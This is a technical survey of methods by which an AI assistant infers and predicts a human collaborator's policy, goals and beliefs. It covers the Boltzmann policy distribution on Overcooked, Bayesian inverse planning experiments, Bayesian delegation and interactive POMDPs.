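To predict a real partner, the assistant must infer which latent vectors fit the partner's actions so far. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two approximations of this inference.

Mean-field variational inference keeps an explicit posterior over the latent vector. It represents each of the 1,000 numbers by its own bell curve, with a mean and a width. After every action, it adjusts the curves to make the observed actions more probable while keeping the curves close to the prior. Each step started from the previous step's curves, so one small adjustment was enough, but the method was still slow.

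The separate bell curves also limit what the assistant can believe. Each curve has one peak, so the assistant can't believe that a number is near −1 or near +1 but not in between. The curves are also independent, so it can't believe, for example, that if one number is high, another is low. If the cook could be either of two quite different kinds, the assistant may have to settle for something in between or commit to one too soon.

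The alternative is to predict actions without computing a posterior over policies. Laidlaw and Dragan sampled 50,000 policies from the approximate BPD, simulated one game with each, and trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict each action from everything before it. Since every game has a different policy behind it, the transformer can predict well only by using early actions as clues to later ones. With unlimited data and perfect training, its output would equal the Bayesian predictive distribution. Most of the computation happens before the assistant meets anyone, but each new kitchen requires a new BPD and transformer.

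### Predicting simulated walkers

The first test used the apple-picking grid. Each simulated walker had a usual way around the obstacle for each direction of travel. Its consistency, the proportion of trips on which it went that way, was between 0.5 and 1. Laidlaw and Dragan scored predictions by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action taken, so lower scores are better.

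As expected, the BPD predicted the most consistent walkers especially well. Surprisingly, it also beat Boltzmann rationality at a consistency of 0.5, where the walker chose a side at random each time and had no habit to learn. The simulated walkers never turned back halfway, and the BPD learned this from their steady progress, whereas Boltzmann rationality always assigns some probability to turning back. The test shows that the method can pick up regularities, but the test's designers had built these into the walkers.

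### Predicting recorded cooks

Laidlaw and Dragan then used Carroll and colleagues' recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked. They chose three layouts: Cramped Room, where the cooks get in each other's way; Forced Coordination, where neither can finish a soup alone; and Coordination Ring, where they share a path around a central counter. Each recording lasted about 1,200 time steps, or three minutes, and each model predicted the person's next action at every step. Guessing evenly among the six actions gives a cross-entropy of ln 6, about 1.79 nats.

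Boltzmann rationality and an agent trained by self-play did no better than random guessing on any layout. The BPD with the transformer did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which was trained on separate recordings of people in the same kitchen. Variational inference did worse than the transformer, and Laidlaw and Dragan attribute this to the restricted posterior. In the three examples of players repeating an inferior action, the BPD came to predict that action, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting a better one that the players never took.

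They also tried to learn each person's policy from scratch, by starting behaviour cloning with a random network and updating it after every action. Like the BPD, this needs no earlier human data, but it generally predicted less well, so a prior based on reward helped prediction within a three-minute game. Setting α to 0.2 gave better predictions than setting it to 1 on all three layouts, which supports the assumption that people are consistent.

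One result is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian account. When Laidlaw and Dragan cut the latent vector from 1,000 numbers to 100, variational inference got worse, but the transformer predicted people as well as before. They then fitted latent vectors directly to the human recordings, and these still predicted people less accurately than the transformer.

Exact Bayesian inference can't predict a whole recording better than the best single latent vector does. The probability it gives the recording is an average over latent vectors, and an average can't exceed its largest member. If each recording had its own fitted vector, either the search missed better vectors or the transformer was doing something other than inference over that prior. Laidlaw and Dragan say they are not sure why the transformer did better, and suggest that transformers may be good at predicting behaviour unlike what they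 trained on. Some of the Boltzmann policy distribution's predictive accuracy may therefore come from the transformer.

### Standing still

Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing in that time step. One reason may be that the game runs faster than people play, so many "stay" actions may only mean that the player hadn't pressed the next key yet. In a later study with the same game, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), people typically took three or four actions in the time intended for ten game steps.

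A model can score well in the main comparison by predicting "stay" most of the time. Laidlaw and Dragan showed this by removing reward from their own method. They drew thousands of policies from the base measure alone, so a policy of walking in circles was as likely as a good one, and trained a transformer on the resulting games. The transformer did about as well as both the BPD and behaviour cloning on the full recordings, largely because it kept predicting "stay".

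They then left out every step at which the person stayed, and they rescaled the forecasts over the other five actions. The version without reward now predicted poorly. This is the best evidence that the reward term improves prediction, since the two versions differed only in that term.

Boltzmann rationality improved when the "stay" actions were removed, though the BPD and behaviour cloning still did better. It had therefore done badly on the full recordings partly because it underestimated how often people pause, since a near-optimal agent rarely does. On the remaining moves, which are the actions that matter to an assistant, the BPD's lead over Boltzmann rationality was smaller. The BPD's cross-entropy was still similar to that of behaviour cloning, but it picked the correct action slightly less often.

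### Cooperating with a human proxy

Laidlaw and Dragan tested teamwork by training assistants with simulated partners and then pairing each assistant with a human proxy made from recordings that the assistants had not used. One assistant trained with the Boltzmann policy as its partner, while others trained with a new partner drawn from the BPD for each game. Each assistant then played 1,000 games of 400 steps with the proxy from each starting arrangement.

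The assistants trained with the BPD scored consistently higher than the one trained with the Boltzmann policy. The main alternative was Carroll and colleagues' method of training an assistant with a behaviour-cloned partner. That assistant beat both self-play and the cloned model itself on all three layouts, and the assistants trained with the BPD did not always match it. They fell short most clearly on Forced Coordination, which Laidlaw and Dragan think may reflect the BPD's lower accuracy on actions other than "stay". In their abstract they describe the BPD as equal to imitation in collaboration, but in the introduction they write more cautiously that it approaches that standard.

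The experiment also tested whether an assistant does better by adapting to its partner. Some of the BPD assistants saw only the current situation, while others could also use the partner's earlier actions. Training the second group directly did not work well, so Laidlaw and Dragan gave these assistants the internal state of a network that had already learned from the BPD to predict people's actions, and trained them for twice as long.

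The assistants with memory scored about the same as those without. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that assistants with memory are hard to train. Another possible reason is that a proxy cloned from many players has few personal habits to learn. An assistant without memory can't update its beliefs about its partner during the game, so its advantage over the Boltzmann assistant must come from practising with a wide range of fairly competent partners.

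All these results are from 2022 and concern tasks with a known reward. The recordings came from real people, but no live person played with any of the assistants. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that the BPD, like Boltzmann rationality, may perform poorly with someone whose behavior is far from optimal.

### Rivals since 2022

A related project from the same laboratory kept the assumption about reward but returned to human data. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained an agent by self-play in many kitchens, then used its network as the starting point for behaviour cloning. They reasoned that people act closer to optimally than at random, so starting with an agent that can already make soup leaves the scarce human recordings for learning how people fall short of optimal play.

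The resulting models worked in kitchens with no recorded games. In simulated tests, assistants trained with them did better than those trained with ordinary cloned models, which did worse than self-play. Here the prior is only a set of initial network weights, and the learning happens before the assistant meets its partner.

Laidlaw and Dragan used a different human model in a later project with other researchers. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps a person build a house in a game like Minecraft without seeing the plan. To train it, the researchers used 18 recorded sessions by five people to compare eight models of the human builder, which did not include the BPD.

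| Model of the builder | Cross-entropy, people building alone | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, close to Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The game has over 20,000 possible actions, and uniform guessing over 20,000 actions would give a cross-entropy of about 9.9. The near-Boltzmann model did worse than that, even though it was given the goal. This agrees with the 2022 finding that reward alone predicts people's actions poorly. The researchers chose cloning with planning, which predicted people's actions almost as well as pure cloning and built at a similar speed to people.

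*AssistanceZero* also supports the idea behind the BPD. A cloned model with access to the builder's earlier actions predicted people better than one given only the current state. The researchers suggest that such a model can represent a mixture of people, and so can infer how skilled a particular builder is. It learned this from recordings, without an explicit prior over policies.

Other projects have tested adaptive assistants with live players. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played with several assistants on Coordination Ring, one of the layouts used for the BPD. Half of them preferred the assistant that adapts by observing its partner's play. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes a test with 40 people on two more complex layouts. Neither project weights policies by an exponential of their return.

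*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) explains people's errors differently, by letting β vary from one situation to another, and offers limited preliminary results. Such a model can describe a cook who is careless only near the pot. But once the values of β are fixed, the model is again a single policy, so seeing the cook repeat a mistake doesn't change its forecast.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) attributes errors to limited computation. A person who can look only a few steps ahead in a maze may take a route that is not optimal under any reward. The method infers both the reward and the person's computational limit from their actions. An estimate of that limit could apply to places where the observer has never seen the person, whereas the BPD's base measure does not link situations in this way.

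*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* explains a partner's behavior by a hidden reward. The researchers assign random rewards to events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and train a simulated partner to pursue each set of rewards. They discard partners that behave much like others and train an assistant with the rest. In tests, human players rated this assistant the most helpful.

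The same paper proves that for any fixed policy there is a hidden reward under which that policy is a reasonable choice. This guarantee is weak because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good. To make useful predictions, the designer still has to decide which rewards a person is likely to have.

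## Goals and beliefs behind the actions

A designer can narrow down the possible rewards by describing a partner the way people usually describe each other, by what they want and believe. A cook who walks to an empty shelf probably wants something and thinks it is there. In Bayesian theory of mind, the assistant infers these goals and beliefs, then works out the policy from them.

A few unknowns can generate many policies. Four possible dishes, three beliefs about where the ingredients are and three degrees of dislike for walking make 36 combinations, and a planning program can turn each one into a complete policy for any kitchen. If someone moves the stove, the program plans again for the same 36 combinations. The assistant can also keep what it has learned, because a partner who wanted tomato soup before probably still wants it. This approach depends on the partner planning fairly sensibly.

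### Planning in reverse

The calculation is called inverse planning, because it works back from actions to the reasons for them. It has four steps:

1. Propose a goal *g* and a starting belief *b* about the world.
2. Compute the value *Q* of each action to someone with that goal and belief, who also learns from what they see along the way.
3. Turn the values into action probabilities, allowing for some mistakes.
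4. Multiply the probabilities of the actions the partner really took, and update by Bayes' rule.

The third step usually applies Boltzmann rationality to one action at a time:

$$\pi_{g,b}(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{\beta\,Q_{g,b}(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{\beta\,Q_{g,b}(s,a')\}}$$

The fourth step is the update from the first section, applied to pairs of goal and belief.

A planner turns each pair of goal and belief into one policy, so a posterior over pairs also gives a posterior over policies. A policy's prior probability is the sum of the priors of the pairs that produce it. In effect, the types are the policies that the planner produces. Any other policy has a prior of zero, whereas the BPD gives some weight to every policy.

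Suppose a partner is equally likely to want onions or tomatoes. The onions are on the left shelf and the tomatoes on the right. There is an 80% chance that the partner knows this and a 20% chance that they believe the reverse. Going to the wrong shelf wastes two steps, and each step lowers the score by one point. With β = 1.1, the partner heads for the shelf that seems right with probability *e*^2.2 / (*e*^2.2 + 1), or 0.9. The partner walks left, sees the onions and turns away. Suppose that someone who wants tomatoes would turn away with probability 0.9, and someone who wants onions with probability 0.1.

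| Goal and starting belief | Before | After walking left | After turning away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onions, shelves right | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Onions, shelves swapped | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tomatoes, shelves right | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Tomatoes, shelves swapped | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

After two movements, the assistant assigns tomatoes a probability of 0.76, and its leading explanation includes a mistake that the partner has already corrected. If it had assumed that everyone knows where things are, it would have one piece of evidence for each ingredient, and the odds would be back to 50:50.

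### Guessing where an alien is going

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason this way. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, described as an alien, move through simple mazes with three marked goals. When the animation stopped partway, they rated how likely each goal was. The model assumed that the dot knew the whole maze, leaving only its goal to infer.

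Some mazes had a wall with a gap that offered a short cut to one of the goals. People rated that goal as less likely when the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, but not when it took the same path round a solid wall. Inverse planning gives the same result because the likelihood of the dot's path depends on the other paths it could have taken.

Baker and colleagues compared three assumptions about goals with a simple rule that uses only the latest move. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the goal was at an earlier point. In a third, they saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average judgements.

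| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop before the final goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best model because most paths pointed fairly clearly to one goal. It went wrong when the last few moves fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier moves could show which was right.

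The third experiment is most like the problem an assistant faces. When the dot passed through the same out-of-the-way spot from several starting points, people expected it to pass through that spot from a new starting point too. A model that allows for a stop on the way can learn this from a few paths, but the fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route.

No single assumption about goals performed best in all three experiments, and the best value of β ranged from 0.5 to 5. An assistant would need to know in advance which assumption and value of β suit its task, or treat them as uncertain too. The correlations measure agreement with human observers. Because the researchers drew the dot's paths themselves, the experiments can't show how often the method would correctly infer a real person's goal.

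### The food trucks

The maze model cannot represent false beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) adds them, using an example in which Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit a campus with two parking spots. A student leaves the office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. The student walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

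People who watched this concluded that the student likes Mexican food best and was looking for the Mexican truck, expecting it to be behind the building, though it wasn't there.

The model represents the student as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for someone who can see only part of the world. Let *b*₀ be the student's starting belief, *d* their liking for each truck, *w* the state of the world, *o* what they see, *b*₁ their belief after seeing it, and *a* their next action. Then

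$$P(b_0,b_1,d,o,w\mid a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid b_1,d)\;P(b_1\mid o,b_0)\;P(o\mid w)\;P(b_0,d,w)$$

From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior, what the student can see from where they stand, how this changes their belief, and how they act on the new belief. Each pair of starting belief and preference defines a different POMDP, so the prior is a distribution over planning problems. Each step the student walks carries a small fixed penalty.

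Baker and colleagues asked 16 people to rate the student's desires and starting beliefs in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, people knew the walker's order of preference among three food carts but couldn't see where the carts were, and had to work out their positions from the walker's search. The table again gives correlations with people's average judgements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
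|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing the penalty for walking made the full model's belief judgements much worse, because a long walk is evidence of a person's expectations only if that person prefers to walk less. The model based on motion cues matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but it needed ten weights fitted to the ratings and another 48 for the second experiment. The second experiment also suggests that an assistant that sees its partner look into a cupboard and turn away can infer what isn't in there.

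The researchers produced 78 scenarios and excluded five that made no sense as the behaviour of a rational agent. That is reasonable in a study of how people explain sensible actions, but an assistant still has to work with its partner during the parts of a shift when the partner's behaviour makes no sense.

### Who is chopping the tomato?

In both studies the observer watched without taking part. *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used inverse planning to decide what to do in a team. Its version of Overcooked has three kitchens and three recipes, which are made up of subtasks such as chopping a tomato or putting lettuce on a plate. In one kitchen a counter separates the cooks completely, so they have to pass things across it.

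Their algorithm, Bayesian delegation, infers an allocation, which says who is doing which subtask. Two cooks and two subtasks allow four allocations, including two in which both cooks work on the same subtask. For an allocation *m* that gives subtask *m*(*i*) to cook *i*,

$$P(m\mid\text{history})\;\propto\;P(m)\prod_{t}\prod_{i}\exp\{\beta\,Q_{m(i)}(s_t,a_{i,t})\}$$

where *Q* is the value of the cook's action for finishing that subtask, and each cook's action probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The prior favours subtasks that the cooks can finish quickly and rules out any that they can't start yet. Each cook includes itself in the allocation and reasons as an outsider would, from the actions everyone has seen.

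The assistant then acts on the single most likely allocation. If the cooks have different subtasks, it plans around the other cook's expected movements. If they share one, it plans as if a central planner were directing both cooks, then carries out its own part of that plan.

The table shows the average number of time steps that teams of identical agents needed, with a limit of 100.

| Agent | Two cooks | Three cooks |
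|---|---|---|
| Bayesian delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same prior, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Updated from equal priors | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Never shares a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Ignores the other cooks | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two cooks, updating beliefs saved only about two steps, not much more than the standard error of either average. Starting from a sensible prior saved 15 steps. Updating mattered more with three cooks, and in kitchens where the cooks could get stuck. For example, one cook may hold a plate and the other some lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down. Wu and colleagues found that agents that didn't update their beliefs often stayed stuck, while agents using Bayesian delegation could get out by giving way.

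The preprint of this work, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), reports results for pairs of different kinds of agent that had never worked together. Bayesian delegation averaged 48.3 steps with the other four kinds of agent, compared with 48.8 for the agent with equal priors and 50.0 for the one that never updates. The comparison is slightly unfair to Bayesian delegation because the other agents' averages include games with it. When the partner was the agent that ignores its partner, Bayesian delegation took 58.9 steps and the agent that never updates took 63.3. With two other kinds of partner, the gap was just over one step.

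These unfamiliar partners were also easy to understand. They all divided the recipe into the same subtasks and used the same kind of planner to move, so the likelihood described their movements well. No humans played with the agents.

In an earlier conference paper, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 45 outside observers to rate what each cook was doing in six short scenes. The ratings correlated 0.73 with Bayesian delegation, 0.64 with its prior alone and 0.29 with equal probabilities. The prior therefore accounted for most of the agreement, as it had for most of the time saved. The 2021 paper repeated the experiment with 60 people, and Bayesian delegation again matched their ratings better than the alternatives did.

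The conference paper also found that the method had the most trouble in the open kitchen, where a cook who moves down could be fetching a plate, heading for the food or getting out of the way.

Bayesian delegation resets to its prior whenever someone finishes a subtask or a new one becomes possible. So it can infer that a partner is chopping the tomato, but it can't learn that this partner always chops the tomato first.

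### Why does the commuter keep taking route A?

In inverse planning with a standard Boltzmann likelihood, the assistant can't learn a collaborator's habits once it is sure of their goal and belief. The same limitation led Laidlaw and Dragan to the BPD.

One reply is that the assistant treats too much as fixed. Suppose it knows that the commuter wants to reach the office, but assigns a 10% probability to the commuter wrongly believing that route B is closed. With the rewards from the previous section and β = 1, someone with that belief takes route A on 95% of days, compared with 27% for someone who knows the roads. The assistant's forecast for the first day is a 33% chance of route A. After the commuter takes route A four days in a row, the probability that they hold the mistaken belief rises to 95%, and the forecast of route A for the fifth day is 92%.

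The assistant has learned the commuter's habit and has an idea of what would end it. If the commuter avoids route B because they believe it is closed, telling them it is open should change their route. But a false belief explains a lasting habit only if the habit keeps the person from finding out the truth, as it does for the commuter, who never tries route B. A cook who opens the same empty cupboard every morning has had every chance to learn that it is empty, so the planning model would predict that they stop.

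A dislike or a private errand can explain why a habit persists even when the person knows the facts. The commuter may hate the traffic on route B, or stop at a bakery on route A. In the third maze experiment by Baker and colleagues, people explained repeated detours in much this way, and the model that best fit their judgments produced similar explanations. After seeing the commuter take route A for four days, the assistant can't tell whether the reason is a false belief, a dislike or a bakery, but it can still predict the route on the fifth day.

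The assistant can also infer how far ahead someone plans, as in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. If route A looks better at the first junction but is slower overall, a commuter who plans only one junction ahead will choose it every day.

Inferring β helps much less. No single value can raise the forecast for route A above 36%, because route B is always at least as likely. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, β varies by situation and multiplies the reward or cost there. A low β brings the effective cost of a place close to zero, so a detour through it can become the most probable path. But only the product of β and the cost affects the likelihood, so an observer can't tell from one person's actions whether that person is careless in that place or doesn't mind it. The paper proposes fitting the model to several people together, assuming they share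 a reward and differ in β. Its author, Osher Lerner, recovered the settings of simulated agents in a small grid but did not run the planned comparison with the BPD on Overcooked recordings.

These replies answer the objection for habits that have a reason. Some habits, such as always passing a table on the left, probably have no reason worth modelling. The designer could add a small penalty to the model of that person for passing the table on the right, and another for the next table, but after enough of these the model would have about as many unknowns as there are situations. It would then lose the advantage of using goals and beliefs, which is that they need few unknowns. For habits like these, a prior over whole policies seems more natural.

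### Language models as part of the planner

In tasks other than mazes, researchers must also decide which goals and beliefs to consider. They increasingly use language models to choose them and to do some of the scoring.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, an early example from 2023, uses the language model only for scoring. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues study a person and a robot who work together to reach one of four gems behind locked doors. The person may start with a request, such as asking the robot to unlock the blue door. For each gem, the program plans a joint route and picks out the steps the robot would have to take. GPT-3 then estimates the probability that someone requesting those steps would word the request that way. The program multiplies this probability by the likelihood of the actions.

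In one example, the person could reach the green gem alone, and the red gem was nearer the red door. The request to open the blue door therefore made both gems less likely to be the person's goal, before anyone had moved. Ying and colleagues compared the program's inferences with the judgements of 120 people, half of whom saw the requests. The correlation was 0.965 with requests and 0.925 from actions alone. The program treats the person and robot as one mind with a shared plan, so it describes what an onlooker can infer, whereas a real assistant would not yet know the plan.

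*AutoToM* (2025) automates more of the process. It proposes which mental variables matter for a question and what values they might take, runs the Bayesian inference, and adjusts the model if the answer is too uncertain. Its poor results in Jha and colleagues' tests fit the objection about habits, since some of the scripts that people acted out, such as patrolling the walls, have no end point that a goal could describe. But AutoToM also did badly with the household agents, where goals should have helped.

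Several projects from 2026 divide the work in other ways. The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) shares a building task with a person who sees the target structure from another side. A language model predicts what the person would do for each structure they might have in mind. A second call to the model rates how well the predictions match what the person did, and this rating replaces the likelihood. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses language models to list the other things a person could have done and to judge their features, then leaves the inference to a conventional model. This fills a gap because the maze experiments show how much the available alternatives matter, but rely on the researcher to supply them.

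The usefulness of a language model's ratings depends on their calibration. If the model overstates how well each action fits a goal, the errors multiply over a long sequence and the posterior becomes too confident. Ying and colleagues chose their version of GPT-3 partly because its probabilities seemed reasonably calibrated. *Who Knows What* (2026) makes the related point that Bayesian inference gives a principled answer once someone has specified the variables, how they depend on one another, and the evidence scores.

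*MindZero* (2026) drops the explicit calculation, on the grounds that the possible mental states are endless and planning for each one is slow. It trains a model to take in images and text and output likely goals and beliefs with their probabilities, which an assistant can use to offer help unasked. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) also trains a network to infer beliefs and desires directly from movements, but keeps them as separate outputs that a researcher can change one at a time. An assistant could use such a model to predict what its partner would do if they knew the cupboard was empty, and then decide whether to tell them.

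## Partners who also reason about the assistant

To predict a cook's next move, the assistant has to keep track of what the cook believes about the assistant. Suppose a pot holds two onions and needs a third, which the assistant is carrying. A cook who has seen the assistant with the onion will probably go for a dish, while one who hasn't will probably fetch another onion, even though both want the same soup and know the kitchen equally well.

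Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, built this kind of reasoning into a planning model called the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP). An ordinary POMDP represents uncertainty only about the world. It can treat another person's actions as random noise with fixed probabilities, but then the planner learns nothing about that person.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also avoided relying on equilibria because a game may have several, with no clear way to choose among them, and because an equilibrium doesn't specify what a player should do if the other player departs from it. Another approach computes the best joint plan for a whole team and assigns each member a part, but an assistant can't assign a part to a stranger. An I-POMDP describes the task from one agent's point of view, so the assistant can plan alone.

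### Beliefs about beliefs

The assistant's belief is a probability distribution over interactive states, each of which combines a physical state of the world with a model of the partner.

A subintentional model predicts the partner's actions without giving the partner beliefs or aims. It might treat every action as equally likely or follow a small set of rules. An intentional model specifies what the partner believes, what they want, which actions they can take, what they can observe, and how actions change the world. It assumes that the partner chooses the best action based on that belief. This resembles the food-truck model in the previous section, except that the partner can also have beliefs about the assistant.

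That belief may include a model of the assistant, which includes a belief about the partner, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi end the sequence at a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on. The cook who works out where the assistant will take its onion is at level 1, so an assistant that predicts this cook must be at level 2.

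Neither agent can directly observe or change the other's model. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes these as the assumptions that agents can't read or control each other's minds. If the assistant tells a cook that a cupboard is empty, the cook's belief changes only because the cook hears the message and updates on it.

### The nested update

After each turn, the assistant updates its belief in five steps:

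1. For each model of the partner, work out how likely each action was.
2. Predict how the physical state changed, given the assistant's action and each action the partner may have taken.
3. Work out what the partner may have observed in the new state.
4. Update the partner's belief inside the model for each of those observations.
5. Weight every resulting pair of state and model by how well it predicts what the assistant itself observed.

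Let *b*(*s*, *m*) be the assistant's probability for physical state *s* and partner model *m*. The assistant takes action *a* and observes *o*, while the partner takes action *c* and observes *z*. The new belief is

$$b'(s',m')\;\propto\;\sum_{s,m}b(s,m)\sum_{c}P(c\mid m)\,T(s'\mid s,a,c)\,O(o\mid s',a,c)\sum_{z}O_p(z\mid s',a,c)\;\mathbf{1}\big[m'=\text{update}(m,c,z)\big]$$

*T* gives the probability of the next physical state, and *O* and *O*ₚ give the probabilities of the assistant's and the partner's observations. The last factor is 1 if the partner's old model becomes *m*′ after that action and observation, and 0 otherwise.

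The sum over *c* is there because the assistant may not have seen what the partner did. HBA assumes that states and actions are visible, but in an I-POMDP the assistant can infer the partner's action from its effects.

### Two players and a tiger

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a game in which two players face the same two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. A player gains 10 points for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 for listening. A player who listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. They may also hear a creak if the other player opens a door, a signal that is 90% accurate. Whenever either player opens a door, the tiger's position for the next turn is random.

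Suppose the assistant has no idea where the tiger is and knows that its partner doesn't either. It listens and hears a growl from the left but no creak.

A partner who thinks the tiger is equally likely to be on either side will listen, so the tiger stays where it is. The partner then hears a growl from the left or the right, and their probability that the tiger is on the left becomes 0.85 or 0.15, respectively. If the tiger is on the left, 0.85 is more likely. These steps give the third column of the table, which doesn't yet account for the growl the assistant heard.

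| Tiger | Partner's probability of "left" | Before using the assistant's growl | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.72 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.13 |

What the assistant heard has a probability of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right. Multiplying and rescaling gives the last column. The assistant is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and about 75% sure that its partner also thinks the left is more likely.

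If both players listen again and the assistant hears the same thing, it becomes 97% sure where the tiger is. If the next turn is the last, a player opens a door when they are more than 90% sure of the tiger's location, and two growls from the same side are enough to make them that sure. The assistant therefore predicts that its partner will open the right-hand door with probability 0.70, open the left-hand door with probability 0.04 and listen again with probability 0.26. If it had treated the partner as fixed noise, as in the ordinary POMDP that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi used for comparison, it would have predicted 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 on every turn.

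In calculations for a player who starts with no idea what the other believes, the I-POMDP's better forecasts add nothing when one turn is left. With two turns, the I-POMDP does better because it accounts for the partner acting differently on the last turn. With three, it gains more because it also tracks the partner's changing belief. A creak also becomes useful. It suggests that the partner will now listen for a while and that the tiger has moved, so the player should disregard earlier growls.

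The players in this game don't share a score, and one player's choice affects the other only by moving the tiger. The example shows how the update works, but not how much it would help a team.

### The price of each level

If the assistant considers *M* models at each level, a level-*l* problem requires solving on the order of *M*^*l* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Each one is hard to solve, and as with HBA, the number of possible futures multiplies with every turn the assistant looks ahead. In the tiger game, which has three actions and six possible observations, each turn multiplies it by 18.

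Beliefs also become difficult to write down. A level-1 belief about the tiger game can be a pair of curves over the partner's probability of "left", one for each position of the tiger. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves. Because the curves can have any shape, no finite list of numbers can describe every level-2 belief.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replaced the exact belief with a set of samples called particles, each a guess at the physical state and a model of the partner. Their interactive particle filter solves the partner's planning problem in each particle, draws an action from the solution and moves the physical state forward. It copies the particle for each observation the partner might have made and updates the partner's belief in each copy. At deeper levels that belief is itself a set of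 particles, so the filter calls itself to update them. Finally, it weights the copies by the probabilities of both agents' observations and draws a new set of the original size from them.

They compared the filter with a method that spreads the same number of points evenly over the possible beliefs. The table gives the time for one update on their computers. In the drone problem, a drone searches nine sectors for a person who may move to avoid it.

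| Problem | Particles or grid points | Particle filter | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, level 1 | 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Tiger, level 2 | 1,000 | 11.7 minutes | 77 minutes |
| Drone, level 1 | 1,000 | 5.3 seconds | 7.3 minutes |
| Drone, level 2 | 200 | 11.2 minutes | Could not run |

The filter is much faster than the grid, but going from level 1 to level 2 in the tiger game still made it about 2,000 times slower. If each of a thousand particles contains a thousand more, the filter has to update a million. Current computers would shorten all these times, but the time would still grow by the same factor with each added level.

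The particle approximation was accurate at level 1. In a three-turn tiger game with 1,000 particles, the worst observed plan lost 2.76 points compared with the best possible one, well below the theoretical bound of 77.57. The paper gives no useful bound for deeper levels, where a small error in estimating the partner's belief can completely change the predicted action.

### How many levels people use

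Doshi, Qu and colleagues (2012) report in *Modeling Human Recursive Reasoning Using Empirically Informed Interactive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that people showed first- or second-level reasoning in games where both players could gain, and that the first level was more common. If people never reason about each other beyond these two levels, an assistant gains little from modeling deeper ones.

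People seem to reason more deeply about each other when one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012) fitted I-POMDPs to participants' choices in such a game, which were consistent with three levels of reasoning. Participants thought they were playing a person, but each group faced one of three artificial opponents: one that ignored their reasoning, one that predicted it, or one that reasoned a step further. For participants who faced the most sophisticated opponent, the I-POMDP predicted how well they did with a mean squared error of 0.0009, compared with 0.0082 for a model that only tracked how often the opponent had made each move. For those who faced the simplest opponent, the frequency model did worse than random guessing.

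To fit the data, Qu and colleagues had to depart from ideal reasoning by raising the likelihood of each observation to a power between 0.05 and 0.22, where a power of 1 would give Bayes' rule. An onion trip that would multiply a cook's odds by 4 under Bayes' rule would then multiply them by only 1.07 to 1.36. An assistant that expects its partner to update perfectly could therefore overestimate how much the partner has learned about it.

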